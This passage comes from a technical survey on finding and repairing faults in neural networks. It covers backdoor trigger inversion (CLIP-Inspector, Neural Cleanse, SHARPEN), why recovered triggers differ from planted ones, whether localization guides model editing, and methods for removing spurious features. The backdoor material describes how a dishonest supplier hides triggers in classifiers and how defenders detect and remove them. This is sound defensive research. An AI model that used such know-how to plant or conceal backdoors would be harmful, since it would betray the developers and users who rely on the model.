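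RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to make patches that cause the network to assign images to the target class, and penalises patches that look like that class. It also set a record in the survey of participants for the 12 original triggers. Like TextCAVs, the other entry with a perfect score, it compares the backdoored network with a clean one, which a developer may not have. Clean ImageNet networks are easy to download, but a buyer of a specialised medical or security classifier may have nothing similar to compare it with.

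Across the original benchmark and the competition, people recognised every patch and every natural feature with at least one method. The style triggers remained unsolved, perhaps because the methods failed to reconstruct them or because a texture such as elephant skin is hard to recognise in a synthetic picture. The survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### CLIP-Inspector and other recent work

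*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adapts trigger inversion to classifiers built on CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". In the kind of prompt tuning the paper studies, a developer leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a small network that adjusts these texts to each image. A dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in that network. The trigger may be a change to the whole image that is too faint for people to see.

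Neural Cleanse is badly suited to this trigger, because its size penalty favours a few pixels with extreme values. CLIP-Inspector instead lets every pixel change, but only slightly. For each class c it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

−(1/|D|) Σ_x [l_c(x + δ) − max_{k≠c} l_k(x + δ)], with |δ_i| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel i.

Here l_k is the score for class k, and D is a set of 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the classes. The expression in brackets is the score for class c minus the highest score among the other classes. Using unrelated images makes sense because a backdoor should work on almost any image, and the developer doesn't have to collect data for the task.

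CLIP-Inspector then checks how often each reconstructed trigger works on other images and how low the loss fell during the search. A class that stands out on both measures is the likely target. If its combined score is at least two standard deviations above the average across classes, the method reports a backdoor.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 classifiers, 10 clean and 40 backdoored, and it labeled 47 correctly. A detector that always reported a backdoor would have been right on 40, so the AUC is more informative: 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, a later pixel-based method. CLIP-Inspector's three errors were one false alarm and two missed backdoors, all on tasks where the classes were hard to tell apart. It has not been shown to work on triggers such as real objects.

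The reconstructed trigger can also be used to repair the network. Jindal and colleagues added it to clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the small network on these images. The average attack success rate fell from 84.37 to 6.10 percent, while accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 80.61 to 80.82 percent. Unlike the detection, the repair requires some labelled images. Repeating the repair with random noise instead of the reconstructed trigger would show how much of the improvement came from finding the right pattern.

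Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme's competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew larger. Statistical tests of the weights were faster but lost much of their power on large networks. Methods for one kind of data often failed on another, and inversion for language models raises further problems because there are so many possible texts.

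### Why a working trigger may not look like the planted one

Trigger inversion optimizes a pattern for its effect on the classifier's output, not for its resemblance to the attacker's trigger, which the developer has never seen. Several different patterns can have the same effect, so the recovered pattern may differ from the attacker's.

Suppose an attacker plants a square of nine white pixels, and the network learns to choose the target label whenever at least three of them are white. Any of the 84 possible sets of three will then work. Neural Cleanse searches for small masks, so it should return one of these sets rather than the full square. This result would describe the network's rule better than the attacker's trigger does, since the other six pixels are unnecessary. It could still mislead someone who searches the training data for images with exactly three white pixels, because the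 poisoned images contain all nine.

Pang and colleagues compared recovered masks with planted triggers of nine pixels. They measured overlap as the number of pixels in both the mask and the trigger, divided by the number in either. For BadNets, the Neural Cleanse mask had a total size of about 5 and an overlap of 0.55. For the attack that optimises trigger and network together, the mask's size was almost exactly right at 8.63, but its overlap was only 0.13, about what two nine-pixel masks would have if they shared just two pixels.

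Methods that detected backdoors better did not always recover the trigger better. ABS, which looks for single units that strongly raise one class, separated most backdoored networks from clean ones more clearly than Neural Cleanse did. But its masks overlapped less with the planted trigger for four of the six attacks where Pang and colleagues could compare the two. They suggest this is because ABS reconstructs the trigger from the most abnormal unit, while the network may spread its response over several. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) suggests that a partial reconstruction can be enough for detection in text too.

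The CLIP-Inspector repair shows that a reconstructed trigger can be useful without looking much like the attacker's trigger. Fine-tuning on the reconstructed trigger greatly weakened the attacker's, so the two probably affect the network in similar ways. Jindal and colleagues also report that images look almost the same with the reconstructed trigger as without it. The reconstructed trigger is therefore faint, like the attacker's, but the two patterns could still be completely different.

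A reconstructed trigger is strong evidence that adding the pattern to the tested inputs makes the network choose the target label. It is weaker evidence about what an attacker planted, and weaker still about whether there was an attacker. The reconstruction can be faithful to the network and still be a poor explanation of how the fault arose.

Making the pattern easier to recognise can introduce a different error. An image generator or a diffusion model tends to turn a vague pattern into a familiar object, which people may find convincing even if the network responds to something else in the picture. Prototype Generation deliberately places few such restrictions on its images for this reason, while acknowledging that they might be harder to read. SNAFUE partially checks for this error by testing natural images directly on the network. If adding pictures of real forks to other photographs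 also makes the network label those photographs "cicadas", the developer has much stronger evidence that the fork is the trigger.

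## What must an explanation contain before it can guide a repair?

A developer who has found a spurious feature or reconstructed a trigger still has to decide what to change in the network, and only some explanations help with that decision. A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows why.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as birds or dogs using the score

f = o + 3b.

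The object o is +1 for a bird and −1 for a dog. The background b is +1 for sky and −1 for bamboo. A positive score means "bird".

| Animal | Background | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Sky | 4 | Bird |
| Dog | Bamboo | −4 | Dog |
| Bird | Bamboo | −2 | Dog (wrong) |
| Dog | Sky | 2 | Bird (wrong) |

The classifier will look accurate if nearly all the available photographs show birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. If an explanation of the first photograph attributes 3 of the 4 points to the background, the developer can predict both errors, because the background outweighs the animal whenever the two disagree. The explanation also suggests changing the background's weight from 3 to 0, which leaves f = o and classifies all four photographs correctly.

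A heatmap that marks only the bird would wrongly lead the developer to expect the right label for a bird in front of bamboo, and it would give the developer no reason to change the background's weight.

The background may also reach the output by more than one route. Suppose two internal units carry the same information, so that

f = o + 1.5b₁ + 1.5b₂, with b₁ = b₂ = b.

This classifier behaves exactly like the first. But if the explanation identifies only one of the units, removing that unit leaves a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the bird in front of bamboo, so the label is still wrong. A developer who tests the units one at a time and looks only at labels might even conclude that neither matters, because removing either one leaves the label unchanged.

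### What the developer needs to know

The feature an explanation identifies must cause the output. A network can contain information about the background without using it, for example in a unit whose outgoing weight is 0. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activations) could predict the background perfectly from that unit, but editing the unit would not change the output.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave it 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed attention. The model flagged only 65 of these, yet a probe of its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the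 top 20 to the levels typical of correctly flagged cases corrected none of the 79 missed hazards.

That result may partly reflect a weak intervention. Doubling the levels also changed no answers, and about 1,455 features were active at once, so 20 of them may have had little influence. A stronger method added a direction computed from the difference between flagged and missed hazards. It corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Even so, a feature can predict the right answer without giving developers a way to produce it.

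The explanation must also identify something the developer can change, such as training data, weights or a direction in the activations. *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (Chai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with concepts. It uses attributions and human annotators to identify the concepts that mislead the network and those it should use, then uses an image generator to make new training examples to match. For example, the concept "bamboo" is useful in such a system because a person can ask for pictures of dogs without bamboo.

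Whether an explanation covers every route depends partly on where the developer computes it. In the example with two units, the gradient with respect to the background is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, which includes the effect of every internal copy. An attribution to the input can therefore capture the background's whole effect without showing which weights to edit, while an attribution to internal units can show the weights but may miss a copy.

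*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace chains of suspicious neurons through the layers. It synthesises inputs to activate these chains and reports a fault detection rate of 96.75 percent, compared with 89.90 percent for DeepFault, which scores neurons individually. It does not test whether editing the chains repairs the network.

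A repair should also spare legitimate uses of the same information. Suppose the bird classifier has a second output that reports the habitat and reads the same background unit. Setting the weight of 3 to 0 leaves the habitat output unchanged, but switching off the unit ruins it. Basu and colleagues found a similar problem in Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in medical concepts. Suppressing hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so the hazard concepts gave no better control than random ones.

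The network's structure may limit how specific any edit can be. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. With the data and algorithms held fixed, models that kept different knowledge more separate forgot the target with less damage to the rest, under all three algorithms. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva (2024) tries to limit such damage by applying a correction only under certain conditions instead of to every input.

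Finally, the explanation must hold for more than one input. The model in the example is linear, so the background has the same weight in every photograph, but a real network might rely on the background only when the animal is small.

The table compares common explanations on these points.

| Explanation | Evidence of cause | What it lets the developer change | Routes covered | Risk to legitimate uses | Inputs covered |
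|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Needs a test with an edited image | Training images | All internal routes from the marked pixels, if the scores are faithful | Does not show whether a region is legitimate | One |
| Concept direction | Needs a test of the output, since a probe alone is not enough | Activations, or images of the concept | Only what lies along the direction | May overlap with useful concepts | Many |
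| Scores for units or weights | Needs a test that changes them | Weights | Only the units found | Units may have other functions | Depends on the inputs used |
| Influential training examples | An estimate of the effect of removing them | Training data | Does not identify the feature | Removal also discards useful information | Usually one |
| Reconstructed trigger | Direct, because the pattern changes the output | Training images with the pattern and correct labels | May be one of several working patterns | Low, unless the trigger is a real object | Many |

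None of these types of explanation is sufficient in every respect, so a developer will usually have to combine them. A heatmap might suggest that the network relies on the background, testing the network on an edited photograph could confirm this, and scores for internal units could then narrow down which weights to change.

### Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact inside a language model shows where to edit the model to change that fact. The tests used GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly, such as the city in which a landmark stands.

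To locate each fact, they used causal tracing.

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Add random noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model loses the answer.
3. Copy the saved activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

The tracing effect is

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy).

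In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noisy one. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, those layers would have a tracing effect of 0.5. Hase and colleagues looked only at the model's MLP layers, which earlier work had linked to stored facts.

They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer, and repeated the edit at different layers. They measured success with the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If causal tracing shows where to edit, edits at layers with a large tracing effect should have high rewrite scores.

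They did not. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could explain with the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both.

| Method and task | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
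|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, inserting a false fact | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| MEMIT (edits five layers), inserting a false fact | 67.7% | 2.4% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, erasing a fact | 64.3% | 2.8% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning five layers, forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The last task closely imitates causal tracing, but even there the tracing effect added only 3.2 percentage points, the largest gain in any combination.

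ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for the tracing effect to explain. MEMIT left about a third of the variation unexplained, however, and the tracing effect accounted for almost none of that third. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer is strong for this kind of fact, although Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only short English prompts and two fairly small models.

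An edit at one layer may override information stored at another. In the bird classifier, for example, raising the object's weight from 1 to 4 gives f = 4o + 3b, which labels all four photographs correctly. But the fault remains, because the background's weight has not changed. If a branch hides half of the bird, so that o = 0.5, a bamboo background gives 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier is wrong again.

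A successful edit is weak evidence that the fault was at the edited location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this by studying truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that pass information between words. They used probes to choose 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads improved the answers more than adding it to random heads, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

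The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets then often did as well as the chosen heads, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, they found 5 that were each sufficient alone, none with high probe accuracy. The other 19 did less well, so the location of an edit still mattered somewhat, but the probes were a poor guide to which heads to edit.

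### When the right location helps

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied that the usefulness of locating components depends on the method used to find them. They agreed that edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. These methods look for components that strongly affect the output, which may be the ones that extract a fact and format the answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the earlier layers that retrieve the fact. In a dataset of athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy in identifying the sport rose quickly.

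Researchers edited facts in three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, letting most of the methods change the same number of weights. When multiple-choice questions tested the edited facts about athletes, edits to the retrieval layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than other edits did. Retraining on some of the original facts recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the retrieval layers. The methods' results were much closer on broader edits, such as changing the sport of every basketball player.

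Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether an edit changed the answer to a given prompt, which edits in many places can do. Guo and colleagues tested whether the change carried over to other formats, and found that the edit's location mattered more there. The second test is more relevant to debugging, because a repair that works only on the input the developer explained is of little use.

A remaining difficulty is that researchers usually do not know where a model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using an attribution method to define the correct location would be circular, because another method's score would then measure only its agreement with the first. They therefore chose the location in advance. When training language models with 1 and 7 billion weights on invented personal details, they let each group of profiles update only its own 5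 percent of the eligible weights.

Existing unlearning methods seemed to work when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the right weights, even a simple gradient method erased the details well and resisted those attacks. This is good evidence that knowing which weights to change helps. But no explanation method identified those weights, and ordinary training may not confine information to a fixed set of weights.

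Other comparisons are harder to interpret. In *CLUE* (2025), unlearning methods that first chose which part of the model to change preserved other abilities much better than methods that fine-tuned the model generally. But the two groups also use different updates, and changing fewer weights may do less damage wherever they are. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen weights would separate these effects.

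The best location for a repair may also change during the repair. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed map of the original model and finds that gradient-based methods better predict which components will matter after an update. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats a location as one piece of evidence for choosing which weights to update, and considers whether that choice should change later.

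### Letting attribution choose the edit

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use attribution to estimate where an edit would help most. Their method needs a corrupted image x̃, which contains the trigger or spurious feature, and a clean version x of the same image. The edit makes one layer respond to the corrupted image as it does to the clean one.

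Let W be the layer's weights, k* its input for the corrupted image, and v* its output for the clean image. The new weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where C = KKᵀ summarises the layer's inputs K on other images, and Λ is a vector chosen to bring W′k* as close as possible to v*. The added matrix is the product of two vectors, so it has rank one. Including C⁻¹ helps to preserve the layer's response to its usual inputs.

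The bird classifier has W = (1, 3). The corrupted image is the bird in front of bamboo, with k* = (1, −1) and a score of −2, and the clean image is the bird in front of sky, with a score of 4, so the edit has to raise the corrupted image's score by 6. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, C⁻¹k* points along (1, −1), and the edit adds 3 × (1, −1). This changes the weights to (4, 0), so the background no longer affects the score. If animal and background always agreed in the training data, C would have no inverse. This is a simple case of a problem that Yang and colleagues prove can arise when k* is unlike the layer's earlier inputs.

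To choose a layer, they calculate integrated gradients with the corrupted image as the baseline. If h_i is the activation of feature i in layer l, its attribution is

M_i = (h_i(x) − h_i(x̃)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h_i dα,

with the gradient taken along the straight line from x̃ to x. The attributions in every layer add up to the same change in output, f(x) − f(x̃), so the layers are comparable. The method then combines them with the direction of the possible edit and selects the layer with the largest score

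‖M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ‖.

After each round of editing, it checks how much the two images still differ and how much overall accuracy has dropped, and chooses a layer again if necessary.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks with a backdoor. Fine-tuning and the fixed-layer edit changed only the last convolutional layer.

| Repair | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet attack success | ImageNet accuracy |
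|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.94% | 93.67% | 87.24% | 69.05% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 13.22% | 91.58% | 21.86% | 68.42% |
| Rank-one edit, fixed layer | 1 | 2.57% | 92.93% | 3.01% | 67.87% |
| Rank-one edit, layer chosen by attribution | 1 | 1.34% | 93.65% | 1.61% | 66.77% |
| Rank-one edit, layer chosen by attribution | 20 | 0.26% | 93.61% | 0.12% | 68.84% |

Most of the improvement came from the rank-one edit, since the fixed-layer version was very effective. Attribution made more difference with another trigger on ImageNet, where attack success was 15.24 percent with the fixed layer and 6.15 percent with the chosen layers. But the attribution version can also edit several layers in turn, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the layers well.

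A more direct test was to edit every layer separately and see which edit worked best. Attribution picked the best layer in 80 percent of cases for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and 50 percent for EfficientNet-B4. The three architectures had 8, 16 and 12 layers to choose from, so random guessing would have been right in about 13, 6 and 8 percent of cases. The test covered only 12 networks, but it suggests that attribution can guide an edit when it measures the effect of editing and not just whether information is present.

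The method also reduced reliance on spurious features. In the skin-lesion images, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Before the repair, the network's accuracy on benign lesions was 87.5 percent with a patch and 61.5 percent without. After a repair using ten cleaned images, it was 62.5 percent with a patch and 61.0 percent without. The network had largely stopped using the patches, but it had not become better at recognising benign lesions. On Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.90 to 69.18 percent, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

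The developer must already know enough about the fault to make a clean image. For the skin lesions, Yang and colleagues made one by covering the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the photograph. Their attribution shows where to edit, but the developer has to find out some other way that the patches are the problem.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, describe SHARPEN, a system that works on individual neurons and weights. It uses Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, to score each neuron's contribution to the output on a triggered image, both in the backdoored network and in a clean version of it. It ranks layers and then neurons by the difference between the two. A gradient-free search algorithm then adjusts the weights of the top neurons to weaken the backdoor while preserving accuracy.

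Unlike many studies, this one compared repairing the chosen neurons with repairing random ones. The table shows the relative change in each fault when SHARPEN repaired the highest-ranked, random or lowest-ranked neurons.

| Fault | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success | −99.12% | −0.51% | −0.05% |
| Success of adversarial noise | −95.00% | −0.48% | −0.66% |
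| Unequal predictions by race | −90.80% | −36.36% | −16.67% |

The ranking clearly helped this search. It may matter less with a more powerful editing method, since Wang and Veitch found that random heads also worked once they had trained the best edit. The number of neurons also mattered, and for the backdoor, results were best with 20. Sun and colleagues think results were poorer with fewer neurons because the selection left out some that the repair needed. This is much like finding only one of the two background units.

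Like TextCAVs, SHARPEN needs a clean network to compare against when looking for a backdoor. In these experiments, the clean network was the same network before the attack, so a developer who still had it could use it instead of the backdoored one.

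## How is a spurious feature removed once it has been found?

Most methods for removing a spurious feature retrain at least part of the network, unlike rank-one edits, which change a layer's weights directly. Before retraining, the developer changes the images, the loss that training minimises or the activations inside the network. These methods differ in how much information they need from an explanation. Some need an outline of the feature in every image, while others need only an expert who can distinguish the classes, such as birds and dogs.

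### Changing the training images

If nearly every dog in the training data stands in front of bamboo, the obvious repair is to add images of dogs in front of the sky. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, a method that repairs object-detecting classifiers in this way by editing existing images. SPIRE usually needs the outline of each object so that it can cut the object out of one image or paste it into another.

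The main example Plumb and colleagues use is a network that detects tennis rackets. In its training data, most images with a racket also contain a person. The network's accuracy on images with rackets was 86.6 percent when a person was present and 41.2 percent otherwise. When they removed the people from images that contained both, the prediction changed 63 percent of the time. The saliency map of one such image could have led a developer to think the person did not matter, yet the network missed the racket once the person was removed. Their method, SPIRE, therefore measures the effect of many edits instead of relying on saliency maps.

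To repair the network, SPIRE evens out the training data. Suppose that 90 of 200 images contain a racket and a person, 90 contain neither, 10 contain only a racket and 10 only a person. The share of images with a person that also have a racket is p = 0.9. SPIRE cuts the person or the racket out of images with both, and pastes one or the other into images with neither. It makes each of these four edits with probability

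(2p − 1) / 2p ≈ 0.44,

which gives 40 new images per edit. Each of the two small groups grows from 10 to 90 images, so a person no longer helps to predict a racket.

The edits leave traces, such as a grey box where a person used to be, and the network could learn to use those instead. In this example, half of the images with a removed object contain a racket, so the box does not help predict whether a racket is present. This balancing fails when edits cannot change the label. For example, moving a few objects cannot turn a runway into a street, so the grey boxes become as closely tied to the label as the original feature was.

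According to Plumb and colleagues, SPIRE repaired such faults better than earlier methods, and the repaired network also did better on two other image collections without further training. Newer methods use image generators, which can change features that can't be cut out of an image, such as a smile or a colour cast.

In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which trains the network on counterfactual explanations. The method requires a teacher, normally a human expert, but the developer doesn't have to name the spurious feature.

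1. Generate several altered versions of each image, each changed just enough to change the network's answer.
2. Ask the teacher whether the true class has changed too.
3. If it has, discard the altered image. If it has not, add the image to the training data with its original label.
4. Fine-tune the network, and repeat the procedure if necessary.

Suppose the generator replaces the sky behind a bird with bamboo, and the network now classifies the image as a dog. The teacher still labels it a bird, so the image joins the training data with that label. The method can therefore work even if the original data contain no birds in front of bamboo. For a classifier that had learned to detect smiles from the opacity of a watermark, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0 to 84.4 percent in one version of the dataset. But it takes a lot of computation, and tasks with many classes need many more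 counterfactuals.

Chai and colleagues generate new images from the concepts that people name. A network that classifies indoor scenes had misclassified an art studio as a museum because of a leather bag, and annotators who saw its heatmap named a camera as a valid concept. An image generator then made pictures of art studios containing cameras. Chai and colleagues kept the pictures that the network classified with the least confidence and that least resembled the misleading concepts.

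Retraining with 1,500 of these pictures raised accuracy from 86.75 to 89.92 percent. When GPT-4 rather than people supplied the concepts, accuracy reached only 87.42 percent, although a current language model might well do better. The study doesn't report worst-group accuracy, so the gain may not come from the model relying less on leather bags. The new pictures also made the mix of objects in the training data more like the mix in the validation data, which could raise accuracy even if the model kept every shortcut.

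### Penalising reliance on the feature

A developer can also leave the images alone and change the loss. A 2017 method called "right for the right reasons" adds a penalty on the input gradient. The developer supplies a mask m, which is 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 elsewhere, and training minimises

L_class + λ Σ_i (m_i ∂F/∂x_i)²,

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

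The bird classifier f = o + 3b shows why penalizing the background weight can work without any new images. If every bird in the training data has sky behind it and every dog has bamboo, then the animal feature o always equals the background feature b. Only the sum of the two weights affects the score, so f = 4o fits the data exactly as well as f = o + 3b. The penalty is 9λ for the original weights and 0 for f = 4o, so training now favors f = 4o, which uses only the animal.

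The XMD tool applies the same idea to text classifiers. It shows the user a score for how much each word influenced an answer, lets the user correct the scores, and fine-tunes the model so that its explanations match the corrections.

The penalty works only as well as the gradient explains the network's output. Because of the saturation problem, a network can have a gradient of 0 at an input whose label depends entirely on the masked feature. Someone also has to draw the mask for each image, and some features have no specific location to mask. If an X-ray is too bright everywhere, the mask has to cover the whole image, including the bones.

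Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, avoid the mask by applying the penalty to a concept direction v inside the network:

(∇_a f(a) · v)²,

where a holds the activations of one layer. This is the square of the concept sensitivity that TCAV uses. The developer only has to say which images contain the feature, not where it is. During fine-tuning, the layers up to and including this one must stay fixed, or the direction would no longer stand for the same concept.

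The method, RR-ClArC, belongs to a family called class artifact compensation (ClArC). An older member, P-ClArC, removes the direction from the activations instead of penalising the network for using it. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces a by

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v,

where z is the average activation of images without the feature. Every image then looks to the later layers as if it had the same, normal amount of the feature. A-ClArC does the reverse. It gives every image the amount typical of images with the feature and fine-tunes the later layers, which learn that the feature no longer distinguishes the classes.

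These methods depend on an accurate direction. Take o and b as the activations of the bird classifier, so that the true background direction is (0, 1), and let z be 0. Removing the true direction leaves f = o, which is right for all four combinations of animal and background. But suppose the developer's estimate is (0.6, 0.8), which is about 37 degrees off. Removing that direction leaves

f = −0.8o + 0.6b,

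which is wrong for all four, including the two that the faulty classifier got right. The penalty is more forgiving in this case. It is also 0 for f = 0.8o − 0.6b, which labels all four correctly, and the classification loss favours those weights. Fine-tuning the later layers after the projection can have the same effect. The resulting classifier still uses the background, though, only now in the opposite direction.

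Dreyer and colleagues compared these methods on four tasks with known spurious features, using several networks. The table gives the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, on test images that contain the feature.

| Task | Spurious feature | No repair | Input-gradient penalty | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from X-rays | Extra brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
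| Skin lesions | Message hidden in the pixel values | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Hair colour | Collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |

The input-gradient penalty worked well on collars but had no effect on brightness, as expected, since brightness has no location in the image. P-ClArC did well on the first three tasks and badly on hair colour, where it also lowered accuracy on images without collars from 93.7 to 56.6 percent. It had probably removed information that the network needed to recognise hair. RR-ClArC had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on every task, and with this network it lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.9 percentage points.

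RR-ClArC can also correct a single class. The timestamps in the ImageNet experiment were spurious evidence for the tench, a fish, but digits are good evidence for a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC change the activations for every class, and both lowered accuracy on clocks and similar classes. RR-ClArC avoided this by applying its penalty only to the tench score.

### Removing a named concept

In principle, concept bottleneck models make spurious features easier to remove. The model first scores an image for concepts such as "hooked seabird beak" or "harbor", then computes the label from those scores, usually with a linear layer. A developer can read the list of concepts and delete the ones that should not affect the label.

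*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) found that deleting spurious concepts from a concept bottleneck model is often not enough. The remaining concepts may carry the same information as the deleted ones, and the model may never have learned to use the right concepts. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the model after the deletion, using a method called CBDebug.

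1. Score every training image for the deleted concepts. These scores v show how much of the spurious feature each image contains.
2. Make a second copy of the data in which the labels y are randomly shuffled, so that the scores no longer predict them.
3. Train a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a pair (y, v) comes from the shuffled copy, and give each image the weight η / (1 − η).
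4. Mix pictures of the deleted concepts into images with low weights, without changing their labels.
5. Retrain the model on the weighted images.

Suppose 47.5 percent of the images show waterbirds on water, 47.5 percent show landbirds on land, 2.5 percent show waterbirds on land, and 2.5 percent show landbirds on water. In the shuffled copy, each of these four groups makes up 25 percent. An ideal classifier would give each image in the two common groups a weight of 25/47.5, or about 0.53, and each image in the two rare groups a weight of 25/2.5, or 10. With these weights, all four groups count equally in training, without anyone labelling the backgrounds by hand.

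Enouen and Galhotra had six people choose which concepts to delete from two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns its concepts as typical image patches, while the concepts in Post-hoc CBM are described in words. The table gives average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, another dataset with misleading associations.

| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
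|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug without added pictures | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

The largest gain was 26.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16.2 points, and reweighting alone did slightly better. The other three gains were between 4.8 and 7.5 points.

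After ordinary retraining, the model relied on the background again, through different concepts. People had deleted "beach", "harbor" and "lake" from the waterbird concepts, and the retrained model used "water" instead. For landbirds, it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo". With CBDebug, the model's strongest concepts described the birds' own features.

A language model can also choose the concepts to delete. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, this raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 percent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. The value of that trade depends on how often the rare group occurs in use. CBDebug treats a concept as spurious for the whole task, so unlike RR-ClArC it can't keep the concept for a class where it is legitimate.

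### Removing features from a language model

The activations of most language models do not come with named concepts. A sparse autoencoder can provide something similar by writing an activation h as

h = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + ε,

where the d_i are fixed feature directions, the f_i say how active each feature is, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to explain. Most of the f_i are 0 for any given input, and people can often tell from the texts that activate a feature what it stands for.

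In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features in a three-step repair method called SHIFT. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies, with a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but in its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Reweighting cannot help here, because there are no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to.

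1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were 0, and keep the features with the largest effects. The estimate adds up gradients between the feature's actual value and 0, much as integrated gradients do.
2. Have a person inspect these features and decide which are irrelevant to the task. Here, those are the ones about gender.
3. Subtract the irrelevant features S from the activations, which gives h̃ = h − Σ_{i∈S} f_i d_i.

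The developer can then retrain the classifier on the edited activations. The table gives results on balanced data. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, and should be close to 50 percent.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
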